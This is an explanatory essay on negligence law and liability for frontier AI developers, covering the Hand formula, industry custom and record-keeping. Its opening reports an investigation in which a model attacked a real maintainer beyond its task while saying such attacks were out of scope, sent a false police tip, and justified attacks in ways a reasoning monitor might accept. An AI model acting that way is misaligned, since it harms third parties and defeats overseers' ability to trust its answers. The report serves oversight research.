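Once a developer knows of a possible harm, it has to look into it, and an easy check, such as asking the model directly, can mislead. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a simulation with no internet access to recreate the moment just before the July attack, when the model was working from a summary of its earlier progress. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it continue the task, it went on attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions.

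Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would cause harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behavior was clear in just three models.

A developer that had only questioned Mythos 5 about the limits of its task would have received reassuring answers. Given this finding, a prudent developer would also observe its models working on long tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated. A developer that dismissed such behavior because "the model knew it was a test" would now be going against published advice.

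Developers also have to examine their own records. The model sent the false tip on July 18, and Anthropic found it on September 28. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip caused little harm because the police system flagged it as spam. If the model had been sending false tips every night, a jury would probably have asked why nobody had looked at the logs.

### Listing the precautions

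The list should cover everything the developer could do, including not releasing the model, with a rough cost for each item. Anthropic's response to the summer's incidents included several measures that belong on the list for a model that might act outside its limits. The company switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspicious) that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

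Some precautions take almost no effort. Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the model's summary telling it not to attack. Mythos 5 attacked in every run without this section, but in 3 of 25 runs with it and the 16 other additions. A prudent developer would certainly write the instruction, but one that relied on it alone would accept an attack in about one run in eight. The researchers point out that developers usually put such limits in the model's main instructions, where the result might differ.

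A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by that reasoning. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by incorrectly reasoning that its targets were simulated, and Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have accepted this justification. A control that blocks the action does not depend on the model's justification.

For the biology model, the list might include a filter on dangerous questions, release only to known customers, and a delay while engineers improve the safeguards. The company can leave out research ideas that practitioners have not yet established. The burden of a filter includes the trouble it causes scientists whose legitimate questions it blocks.

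### The Carroll Towing test

The best-known rule for choosing among precautions comes from a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944 the attendant of the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, left it moored on the Manhattan waterfront and went ashore. The next afternoon, 21 hours later, a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines while moving other barges, and six barges broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's bottom. Tugs with pumps nearby could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

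The owner wanted compensation for the whole loss, so the court had to decide whether the owner had been careless too. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who does not take a precaution is careless if

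*B* < *P* × *L*.

Judge Learned Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that the harbor was crowded with wartime traffic, the days were short and the crews were in a hurry, so an accident was likely enough that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. He left open whether that was necessary at night, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison".

An attendant could not have kept the barges from breaking loose, but could have prevented the sinking. The court therefore reduced the owner's compensation only for the sinking, to two thirds of that loss. A precaution counts for the harm it would have avoided, and most AI precautions avoid only part of the risk. Suppose a precaution costing *B* lowers the probability of a loss *L* from *P*₀ to *P*₁. Without it, the expected loss is *P*₀ × *L*. With it, the total expected cost is *B* + *P*₁ × *L*. The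 precaution is worth taking if the total is smaller:

*B* + *P*₁ × *L* < *P*₀ × *L*, or *B* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*.

Hand's version is the special case in which the precaution removes the risk entirely, so that *P*₁ is zero.

### Working the example

The biology company estimates that its model, if released as it stands for one year, has a 1 in 500 chance of enabling an attack that does $500 million in damage, the smallest dollar loss that SB 1047 would have counted as a critical harm. A $300,000 filter would reduce the chance to 1 in 2,000. Delaying release to improve the model's own safeguards would reduce it by the same amount but cost $2 million.

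The probability of the attack falls by 0.002 − 0.0005 = 0.0015, so with $500 million in damage, the expected loss falls by $750,000. Reasonable care requires the filter, which costs less than that, but not the delay, which costs more. If the attack would do $50 billion in damage, the expected loss falls by $75 million and reasonable care requires both.

| | $500 million loss | $50 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
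| Expected loss without a precaution (1 in 500) | $1 million | $100 million |
| Expected loss with one (1 in 2,000) | $250,000 | $25 million |
| Saving | $750,000 | $75 million |
| Does the company owe the $300,000 filter? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it owe the $2 million delay? | No | Yes |

The table treats each precaution on its own, but a company that already has the filter should ask what the delay would add. If the delay would cut the remaining risk by another three quarters, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 8,000, it would save a further $18.75 million at the larger loss and still be well worth its cost. If it would stop only the attempts that the filter already stops, it would add nothing, and reasonable care would not require it.

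The comparison also depends on how long the model will be in use. If it will be used for three years and the delay lowers the risk in each year, the saving at the smaller loss is $2.25 million, and reasonable care requires a delay that would have been too expensive for a one-year product. A developer that compared a one-time cost with a single year's benefit would systematically reject precautions that it owed.

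The company then has to judge the remaining risk. Hand's comparison also applies here, because withholding the model is itself a precaution, and its burden is the value the company and its users would lose. Assuming the larger loss, the expected harm with both precautions in place is $6.25 million a year. A company could reasonably release a model that creates $20 million of value, but if a niche model were worth only $5 million, a prudent company would shelve it or remove its knowledge of biology.

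These calculations assign a dollar value to lives. The US Department of Transportation has valued a prevented death at roughly $13 million, and at that rate a $50 billion loss is equivalent to nearly 4,000 deaths. The formula treats a 1 in 2,000 chance of 4,000 deaths the same as two certain deaths. Many people would consider the first much worse because a disaster of that size harms a whole society, and a jury would be free to agree with them.

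### The same facts under reasonable assurance

Suppose instead that the company needs reasonable assurance that the yearly chance of such an attack is below 1 in 10,000. With the filter, its best estimate at the smaller loss is 1 in 2,000, so it cannot release the model, even though the delay would cost $2 million and save $750,000. The company has to reduce the risk further and gather evidence that it has done so, or withhold the model.

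The two standards also differ in how good the estimate must be. Under reasonable care, a company could use the 1 in 2,000 figure if it came from a careful discussion among experts, because a prudent developer with no better method would do the same. Under reasonable assurance, a figure based mostly on opinion would probably not support a confident claim, even if it were 1 in 20,000.

Reasonable care can demand more than reasonable assurance. If the limit on the probability of a $500 million loss were 1 in 1,000 and the company had strong evidence that the true probability was 1 in 2,000, it would have met the reasonable assurance standard and could stop there. Reasonable care would still require it to consider a $100,000 monitoring system that halved the remaining risk. The system would reduce the expected loss by $125,000, so the company would be careless to leave it out.

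Cost can matter where the law requires assurance only against unreasonable risk, as the June 2024 draft of SB 1047 did. Even under that draft, a company could not have used cost to excuse weak evidence about the size of the risk.

### SB 1047's four factors

The last version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had exercised reasonable care, and called them "relevant but not conclusive":

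- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it implemented and followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- the quality and rigor with which it investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

Suppose the biology company's protocol treats a model as dangerous only if a trial shows a statistically significant advantage. The company followed this rule exactly, so it does well on faithfulness. It does badly on quality, because a small trial can easily miss a real advantage. The protocol would also look inferior if a rival had a more cautious rule.

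The company's record on rigor is mixed. Its use of outside biologists and a comparison group counts in its favor, but a jury would want to know what it did when the biologists disagreed about the test. If the company added the filter and explained why it had rejected the delay, it would have a fair case at the smaller loss. Its case would be poor at the larger loss, because a better trial and a $2 million delay would each have cost little relative to the risk.

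Three of the four factors concern the protocol, and none covers the cost of a precaution or the size of the possible loss. A developer could have scored well on all of them and still left out a precaution that was plainly worth its cost. Because the factors were "relevant but not conclusive," a jury could still have found that developer careless. The bill would also have required a yearly statement assessing the risk that following the protocol would not be enough. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court has to use the factors, but a developer can still use them as a checklist.

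### How car makers certify their own vehicles

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, car makers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. No agency approves a new car before it goes on sale, but the government buys some cars afterward and tests them. Selling a car that fails a standard is unlawful, but the Act excuses a maker that proves it had no reason to know of the failure despite exercising reasonable care. This reverses the usual burden of proof in a negligence suit.

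The excuse spares the maker a penalty, but the maker must still notify owners and repair the cars free of charge. A law for AI could work the same way. A developer would certify a specific result, much as it would under a rule of reasonable assurance. If the result turned out to be wrong, the developer would have to withdraw or fix the model, but it would pay a penalty only if it had not taken reasonable care.

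Two differences make this harder for AI. Federal car standards set measurable limits, such as how far a crash may compress a test dummy's chest, but nobody has agreed on a comparable limit for how much a model may help a novice in biology. A developer also cannot recall an open model, although recalling a model that runs only on the company's own servers is easier than recalling a car.

### Guessing the probabilities

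Nobody knows whether the yearly chance in the worked example is 1 in 500, but the answer often stays the same even if the estimate is far off. At the smaller loss, the filter is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance by at least 1 in 1,667, so the company's estimate could be two and a half times too high without changing the answer. At the larger loss, the delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance by at least 1 in 25,000, so the estimate would have to be almost 40 times too high before the company could skip the delay.

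Rough estimates therefore cause the fewest problems where the stakes are highest. When the decision is close, the company can pay for a better estimate. But a larger biology trial is worth its cost only if the result could change what the company does. If the filter and the delay are necessary under any plausible result, the money is better spent on them.

If two experts disagree about the chance of a harm and the company thinks each is equally likely to be right, the correct figure is the average of their probabilities. For example, if one biologist puts the yearly chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, the average is about 1 in 200. Using 1 in 1,000 because it feels like the middle would understate the expected loss, which depends mostly on the more pessimistic estimate.

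The same property also lets people abuse the formula in the other direction, since anyone can imagine a loss so large that even a tiny probability of it would justify any precaution. Negligence law partly addresses this by requiring that the harm was foreseeable, so a plaintiff needs some evidence that it was a realistic possibility at the time. Such evidence exists for cyberattacks by AI models but is thinner for some of the more speculative disasters, where the formula gives little guidance.

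### How literally courts take the formula

Courts seldom work through the multiplication in the Hand formula. Justia's commentary on *Carroll Towing* calls the formula useful for understanding negligence but "somewhat misleading" because there are many ways to evaluate each variable. Hand himself wrote in *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940) that the factors were for practical purposes impossible to quantify. California's standard jury instruction describes a reasonably careful person and includes no formula.

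A developer should therefore not expect a calculation to protect it in court. It can still use one to make decisions, because a sensible jury would consider the same three variables, and writing them down shows which precautions the company rejected for no good reason. But jurors can react badly to a company that weighs safety against money. In the 1970s a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, meant to punish rather than compensate, after hearing that Ford had not made inexpensive fixes to the fuel system of its Pinto. The judge reduced the award to $3.5 million. Ford would have been at fault under the formula as well, since the fixes were cheap. A company is in a harder position when it correctly rejects an expensive precaution and then has to explain that decision to the family of someone who died.

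### Losses too large to pay

Weil (2024) argues in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that developers of frontier models should be strictly liable for the harm their models cause. Under negligence law, a developer that has taken every precaution worth its cost pays nothing even if its model causes a disaster, so the victims bear the loss. Strict liability would give developers a reason to look for precautions that nobody has thought of yet. Negligence law gives them little reason to do so, because no plaintiff could show that a reasonable developer would have used such precautions.

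Weil is also concerned that a catastrophe could cost more than a company and its insurers can pay. This weakens any system based on damages, including strict liability. Suppose the company in the example is worth $10 billion and the loss is $50 billion. An $18 million precaution that cuts the yearly chance from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000 would save the public an expected $75 million. Under strict liability, the precaution lowers the company's own expected payments by only 0.0015 × $10 billion, or $15 million, so the company would save money by skipping it. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees the company from liability, which is worth 0.002 × $10 billion, or $20 million, so the company would take it. Negligence gives the better incentive in this example if courts can reliably tell whether the company was careful.

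Weil therefore proposes two additions to strict liability. Developers would have to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models, so they would have to persuade an insurer to cover a risky model before releasing it. Courts would also award punitive damages in smaller cases, based on the size of the uninsurable disaster the company had risked, so that it could pay for its catastrophic risks while it still had money.

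Both additions have problems. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and no policy would cover the largest ones. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so a careful developer would not face them unless the legislature changed the rule. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of more than about nine times the compensatory damages will be constitutional, although it has let juries consider harm that the conduct was likely to cause.

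Courts could impose strict liability without a new statute if they classed frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Under the test that Weil quotes, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Very few companies train frontier models, so Weil thinks the second condition is clearly met. Whether the first is met depends on how well precautions work. If a filter and a delay make an attack very unlikely, the developer can argue that the activity is not abnormally dangerous when done carefully.

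Critics say strict liability would discourage innovation. Weil replies that a model whose benefits exceed its harms should still be profitable when its developer pays for the harms. But developers don't collect all the benefits. If a model helps researchers find a cheap drug, most of the gain goes to patients, while the developer would pay for all of the harm, at least up to what the company is worth. Strict liability might therefore keep some models from being released even though they would do more good than harm.

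Choi objects to strict liability on different grounds. It works best when the defendant knows how to prevent the harm cheaply and only needs an incentive to do so. If developers do not know how to make their models safe, he argues, strict liability merely penalizes them and deters them from releasing anything. He accepts that people who think AI is not ready for public release should prefer strict liability for that reason.

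## Using industry practice as a defense

A developer accused of carelessness may skip the cost calculations and argue that it did what other leading developers do. Lawyers call an industry's common practice "custom." A defendant that followed custom has evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still decide that the whole industry was careless. American lawyers usually trace this rule to a 1932 case about two tugboats with broken radios.

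### The T.J. Hooper

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for New York, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only port of refuge on the route. A gale struck the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank the day after. Government radio forecasts had predicted rising winds. Four other tugs with similar tows had gone into the breakwater, and the captains of three testified that radio reports had helped persuade them. The captains of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had brought their own radios, but neither worked properly. The *Montrose*'s captain admitted he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast.

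At trial, in *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.*, industry custom counted against the tugs' owner. Judge Coxe cited one captain's testimony that 90 percent of tugs on the coast carried radios, found that radio use amounted "almost to a universal practice," and held that the owner had a duty to supply working sets.

The appeal court upheld the result for a different reason. In *The Tj Hooper*, Hand (1932) saw no general custom of owners supplying their tugs with radios, since only one company did so and the rest left it to their crews. He held the owner liable anyway, weighing much the same factors he used in the *Carroll Towing* formula 15 years later. A suitable radio cost little, was reasonably reliable, and gave warnings that a tug with a long, heavy tow could get no other way. Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but he wrote that "a whole calling may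 have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts therefore make the final decision on what is required, and for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Many accounts of the case simplify it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), for instance, write in *Catastrophic Liability* that going without a radio receiver was common practice. If the captain's 90 percent figure was right, most tugs had a radio, though few owners had paid for it. Hand wrote that "some had them, some did not", and that a court could then say the companies that had them were right and the others "too slack". He did not need his broader statement, that a court may condemn a practice everyone follows, to decide the case. His narrower point about mixed practice also matters for AI developers, because their safety practices differ a good deal.

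### Custom as evidence today

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts is an influential summary of American tort law. Under the section quoted in H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, compliance with custom is evidence that a defendant was not negligent, but a jury can still find that it was. A New Mexico jury instruction published by NMOneSource applies the same rule to industry standards and codes. Its notes add that following a custom does not excuse breaking a government requirement. By that reasoning, a developer that violated SB 53 by ignoring its own safety framework could not defend itself by showing that its rivals ignored theirs.

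California judges tell jurors that they may "consider customs or practices in the community" when deciding whether a defendant acted reasonably. In *Richards v. Relles*, a California court said that custom excuses a failure only if the custom is consistent with due care.

The California Court of Appeal's *Doe v. USA Swimming* (2022) shows how much custom may help a defendant. A young athlete whose coach had sexually abused her sued the sport's national body. USA Swimming offered parents voluntary training on preventing abuse, but only about 1.4 percent completed it. An independent assessment commissioned by USA Swimming recommended making the training mandatory, but the organization kept it voluntary. The athlete's lawyer argued that requiring it would have been a minimal burden because the materials already existed, but one of her own experts testified that he knew of no youth sports organization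 in the United States that required such training for parents. The jury found that USA Swimming was not negligent, and the appeal court upheld the verdict. Jurors do not explain their verdicts, so we cannot be sure that custom decided the case.

The trial judge had also refused to tell the jurors that reasonable measures could include training parents. The California Court of Appeal agreed, because juries normally decide what care requires on particular facts. In a suit over an AI model, a judge would probably describe reasonable care just as generally and leave the jury to decide whether the developer should have had a biology filter. Jurors who have never worked with such filters would want to know whether other companies use them.

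Ordinary people may give custom more weight than the law does. In an experiment described on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, participants were more likely to consider skipping a precaution negligent if they were told it was common. The economics of the precaution did not determine their answers. A developer that rejected a common safeguard for sound economic reasons might therefore lose before a jury, and one that omitted a cheap but unusual safeguard might win.

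### Why courts have treated doctors differently

Courts have traditionally defined the standard of care in medical malpractice by professional custom. Peters (2024) quotes a Connecticut appeals court that in 2012 required the skill, care and diligence "customarily demonstrated by physicians in the same line of practice". A Missouri court justified this approach in 1937 by saying that juries should not be "turned loose" to condemn a treatment that the most skillful surgeons uniformly used.

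AI developers could make the same argument, since most jurors know no more about testing a model than about surgery. But states license doctors, medical schools train them for years, and hospitals have seen how common treatments turn out for many patients. Frontier developers need no license, and their safety practices are only a few years old. The special rule for doctors is also weakening. In 2024 the American Law Institute finalized a restatement of malpractice law that bases the standard of care on what a reasonable physician would do. Customary practice informs that standard but does not determine it, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*.

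### What frontier developers customarily do

Before a developer can rely on custom, it has to show what the custom is. The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI. It scores the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score comes with the relevant quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

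The scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

| Area | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
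| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The imaginary company would score three times as high as the median company by making only promises that at least one real company had already made. Even Anthropic's score was less than two thirds of the ceiling.

Some practices are common enough to count as custom. Frameworks typically name categories of catastrophic risk, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, set capability thresholds, and describe safeguards for a model that crosses one. They also typically mention pausing, but most companies hedge such significant steps with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

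Other practices vary between companies. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive role similar to a chief risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Outside testing was still uneven in summer 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's index credited OpenAI for its varied use of outside testers.

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because their thresholds used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. For the risk of losing control of a model, companies mostly described research directions instead of safeguards.

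A low score does not show that a company was negligent. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from older industries with decades of practice. They also scored written promises rather than conduct, and a company might do more or less than it promises. The study came out just before SB 53 took effect. A court would want evidence of what companies were doing when the defendant released its model, which might be quite different from what they had written in 2025.

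### How custom helps and hurts a developer

Suppose the biology company releases its model without a filter on dangerous questions, though most of its rivals use one. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat failure to follow safety-oriented customs and standards as strong evidence of negligence. The rivals' filters would also make it hard for the company to argue that a filter is infeasible or unaffordable. It would need to explain why its case was different. For example, it might have removed the relevant biology from the model's training data, so a filter would add little protection.

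Following industry practice helps the company's defense but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. Suppose every developer runs biology trials with 40 volunteers in each group. The company's trial would look normal, but a statistician could testify for the plaintiff that a trial of that size can easily miss a real danger. The jury could then decide that the whole industry's trials were too small for the harm at stake.

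Both sides may rely on custom in the same case. *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (Kruger, 2018) concerns a driver who lost control of a 2005 Toyota pickup on a wet mountain road and suffered severe spinal injuries. He argued that the truck should have come standard with stability control, a system that brakes individual wheels to help the driver steer. It would have cost about $300 to $350 per truck, and a Toyota engineer had recommended it. The driver pointed out that major car makers fitted it as standard to their sport-utility vehicles. Toyota answered that no competitor even offered it on a 2005 pickup. The jury found for Toyota, and the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

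A developer that does more than its rivals strengthens its own case and weakens theirs. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company commits to a safety measure, others find it harder to call the measure impractical or premature. This follows Hand's reasoning about the tugs that had radios, but those radios were on sale, cheap and reasonably reliable. A safeguard that one developer has used on a public model for a year is comparable, but negligence law does not expect companies to adopt a technique that exists only in a recent research paper.

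A developer's own published policy can be the most damaging comparison. California courts let jurors consider an organization's safety rules as evidence of what care required. If a company promised to delay any model whose biology results were ambiguous and then released one, it would have to explain why it broke a rule it had thought necessary. The jury could still find that the rule was stricter than reasonable care. Using a company's promises against it in this way penalizes ambitious promises, as SB 53 does, and gives lawyers another reason to prefer phrases like "as appropriate". But a framework full of such phrases is weak evidence that the company was careful, because it shows little about what the company had decided to do.

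### Whether a few firms can set a low custom

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so each has considerable influence over what counts as normal. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's irresponsible practices could spread, because competition weakens the others' incentive to be careful. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, and that several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One condition is that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

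Measuring a model's risk against models already on the market has some logic, because keeping a dangerous ability out of one model prevents less harm if anyone can already get it from another. But small increases compound. If each new model is 10 percent riskier than the riskiest one on the market, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times its starting level, and every company can truthfully say that it stayed close to its competitors.

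A plaintiff's lawyer could use the California Supreme Court's reasoning in the Toyota case against a developer that relies on such a custom. Kruger wrote that industry practice can be useful evidence because competing manufacturers' independent decisions may reflect their own research and experience. If developers relaxed their safeguards because their rivals had, their agreement shows very little about what is safe. The lawyer could also point out that AI developers' practices are based on less experience than those of older industries, which became safer by learning from accidents. The jury would probably still hear what the other companies did.

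Jurors can also compare a developer with published standards. The best known in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Companies use it voluntarily. Kierans and colleagues argue that it may already carry legal weight because American courts ask what practice is reasonable, not merely what is common. However, the framework deals mainly with how an organization manages risk and leaves the organization to decide how much risk to accept. A company could follow it faithfully and still set its biology threshold too high. Kierans and colleagues want the next version to require companies to document their risk trade-offs and the reasons for them.

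Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office safety frameworks that meet stated criteria. An American jury would not have to follow the code, but a developer that meets a requirement in Europe would struggle to argue that the same step was impractical in California.

An expert witness could also tell jurors that internal auditors and risk officers are ordinary in other dangerous industries and ask why an AI company has neither. The defense would reply that frontier AI is too different for the comparison to mean much. The Toyota jury heard a much closer comparison, between sport-utility vehicles and pickups, and still found for Toyota. Plaintiffs may also have trouble finding experts, because many of the people who know most about testing frontier models work for the companies that build them.

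Courts can find a whole industry careless, but this power works best when the industry has been slow to adopt a proven precaution. It is less useful for the risk of losing control of a model, because developers have few proven safeguards. The plaintiff might have to argue that no reasonable company would have released the model at all, and a jury may be reluctant to find that every leading company acted unreasonably.

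Low industry custom would therefore protect developers most in areas where all of them are weak, such as unknown risks and risk tolerance. In areas where at least one company does better, such as governance, a plaintiff can point to that company without asking the jury to condemn the whole industry.

### Custom under reasonable assurance

Industry custom is a weaker defense for a developer that must have reasonable assurance, because its competitors' practices are not evidence about its own model. SB 1047's earlier drafts required a developer's protocol to provide reasonable assurance, however it compared with others. The final text replaced that standard with reasonable care and listed comparison with other developers' protocols as a factor in judging it.

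In the Toyota case, again a close parallel, the driver sued under strict products liability, which concerns whether a product is defective, not whether its maker was careful. Kruger explained that a product can have the same safety features as every competitor and still be defective. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape liability by using custom to show that it acted reasonably. Jurors may consider custom only for what it reveals about the design, such as whether a safer alternative was feasible and what it would have cost. If courts treat AI models as products, which they have not settled, some developers could face this limit without any new AI statute.

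If five competitors released their models after running biology trials as small as the company's, the range of plausible results for the company's own model would not narrow. Their decisions might persuade a jury that releasing the model was reasonable, but would not be evidence that it was safe.

Other companies' models can sometimes provide evidence that a new model is safe, although those companies' conduct cannot. If the new model scores lower on every relevant capability test than one the public has used for a year, the older model's safety record supports a claim that the new one is safe. That support is modest when the feared harm is a rare catastrophe, and the tests would have to cover what each model can do after fine-tuning.

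## Writing and keeping the record of an assessment

A developer that has tested its model, chosen its precautions and compared itself with its rivals may have to prove years later that it did so. By then the people who made these decisions may have left the company, and the model may be out of use. Their written record will be the main evidence of what they knew and why they acted as they did. It also gives the company some protection against being judged in hindsight.

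### What the record should hold

The PCAOB's standard on audit documentation requires enough detail that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job could understand the work, its results and who did it. Once auditors have closed a file, they may add to it but not delete anything, and they must date and explain each addition. An AI developer could adopt both rules for its assessments. A dated late addition does little harm, but a rewritten page gives a lawyer reason to question the rest of the record.

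The record should begin with the question the company was trying to answer, because a good answer to a narrow question can leave a large risk unexamined. It should list every test with its result, including failed and abandoned runs, and name the person who made the decision. It also needs a dated account of what the company knew at the time from published research and its own logs. It should include the options the company rejected, since a plaintiff will usually name a precaution and ask why the company did not take it, and the views of staff who disagreed.

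An entry for the imagined biology company might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and version | March 3, 2027. Model version 4.2, with biology filter 1.3. |
| Question | Does this version, with its filter on, make a person with no biology training more than slightly more likely to produce a dangerous pathogen than a search engine would? "Slightly" means 5 percentage points on the trial tasks. |
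| Tests and results | Volunteer trial, filter off: 8 of 40 finished the tasks with the model, 5 of 40 with a search engine. Plausible range: from 9 points in favor of the search engine to 24 in favor of the model. Filter test: 30,000 attempts, none successful, but based on only 300 different tricks. |
| Known on this date | No public report of a novice making a pathogen with a model's help. No known general way past the filter. Two of the five outside biologists doubt that the tasks resemble the hard parts of the real work. |
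| Options | Release without the filter: rejected, since the filter costs $300,000 and saves an expected $750,000 a year. Delay for better safeguards, at $2 million: rejected, since it would save a further $187,500 a year if an attack did $500 million in damage. Larger trial, 400 people in each group: adopted. |
| Dissent | R. Osei, biosecurity lead, thinks an attack could do $50 billion in damage. The delay would then save $18.75 million a year. Osei recommends waiting. |
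| Decision | L. Marin, chief safety officer: release to 300 known customers only. Osei may be right about the damage, so general release waits for the larger trial. |
| Next review | June 1, 2027, or at once if anyone finds a general way past the filter. |

If something went wrong, a plaintiff's lawyer would read Osei's objection to the jury. But the jury would also see that the company took it seriously enough to restrict the release. The entry would be much more damaging if Marin had overruled Osei without giving a reason. The admission that the 30,000 attempts came from only 300 tricks also helps the company, because it shows that the staff understood the weakness of their figure. The entry leaves out the source of the company's probabilities, so the supporting file would have to include it.

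### SB 1047's rules on records

SB 1047, a California bill that never took effect, had the most complete legal rules for recording an assessment. The Legislature's final text would have required a developer to record the specific tests and results behind its assessment in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". For an AI model, that means recording the exact version, the wording of the prompts, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. For a trial with volunteers, it also means recording their backgrounds and how much time they had. Outsiders would need the model itself to check the original result, but these provisions did not require a developer to keep the weights of a retired model.

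In its July 2024 letter on the bill, Anthropic (2024) asked legislators to lower their expectations of "completely precise and independently reproducible testing procedures". It described safety policies as "wet clay" and warned that overly prescriptive rules could lock the industry into poor practices. The August amendments let developers record their tests "as and when reasonably possible", but kept the requirement that others be able to replicate them. This was a fair compromise, because describing a test after running it takes much less work than the test itself and does not stop the company from using a better one next time.

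The chief technology officer or someone more senior also had to sign a statement for the Attorney General within 30 days of a model's first release, and then every year while the model remained in use. The statement had to describe how the signer had checked that the company complied, including the materials they had reviewed, the testing done to support the statement and the contact details of any outsiders they had relied on. Officers who had read only a summary would have had to disclose that, which gave them a stronger incentive to read the file than a signature alone would.

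The bill dealt with dissent separately, requiring developers to give employees a way to report safety concerns anonymously inside the company, keep each report and the response to it for at least seven years, and share them every quarter with officers and directors not implicated in them.

### How long to keep it

SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the test records, the safety protocol with its revisions, and the auditors' reports for as long as the model was available, plus five years. A company that offered a model from 2027 to 2030 would have kept its file until 2035. The developer of an open model might have had to keep the file indefinitely, since it cannot recall the copies. That seems right, because the danger would last as long and storage is cheap.

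The laws that states have since enacted require much less. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact sensitive information from the documents it publishes, but requires it to keep the redacted information for five years. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same rule. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the stricter version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 required a yearly audit and made the developer keep the audit's summary report for the life of the model plus five years. The 2026 rewrite dropped these requirements.

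| Law or rule | What the company must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Safety protocol, test details and results, audit reports | While the model is available, plus 5 years |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Employees' internal reports and the responses | At least 7 years |
| California SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years |
| New York RAISE, December 2025 text (replaced) | Documents on the safety protocol | 5 years |
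| New York RAISE, December 2025 text (replaced) | Summary report of the yearly audit | Life of the model, plus 5 years |
| New York RAISE, final text | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years |
| Illinois SB 315 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit reports | While the model is deployed, plus 5 years |
| US customs law | Records of each import | 5 years |
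| PCAOB audit standard | Audit documentation | 7 years |

SB 53's rule on redactions covers very little of an assessment. If the biology company publishes a summary of its trial and blacks out one sentence that names a pathogen, the law requires it to keep that sentence for five years, but not the volunteers' results. Five years may also be too short. Someone injured in California usually has two years from the injury to sue, so harm in 2034 from a model released in 2027 could lead to a suit in 2036.

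The Illinois act comes closest to SB 1047, but it applies the longer retention period only to the audit report. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so the developer of an open model could argue that deployment ended when it took down its own download page, even though copies were still circulating. The act also lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying. The developer may therefore hold the only full set of the evidence its auditor saw, and nothing in the audit provisions requires it to keep that evidence as long as the report.

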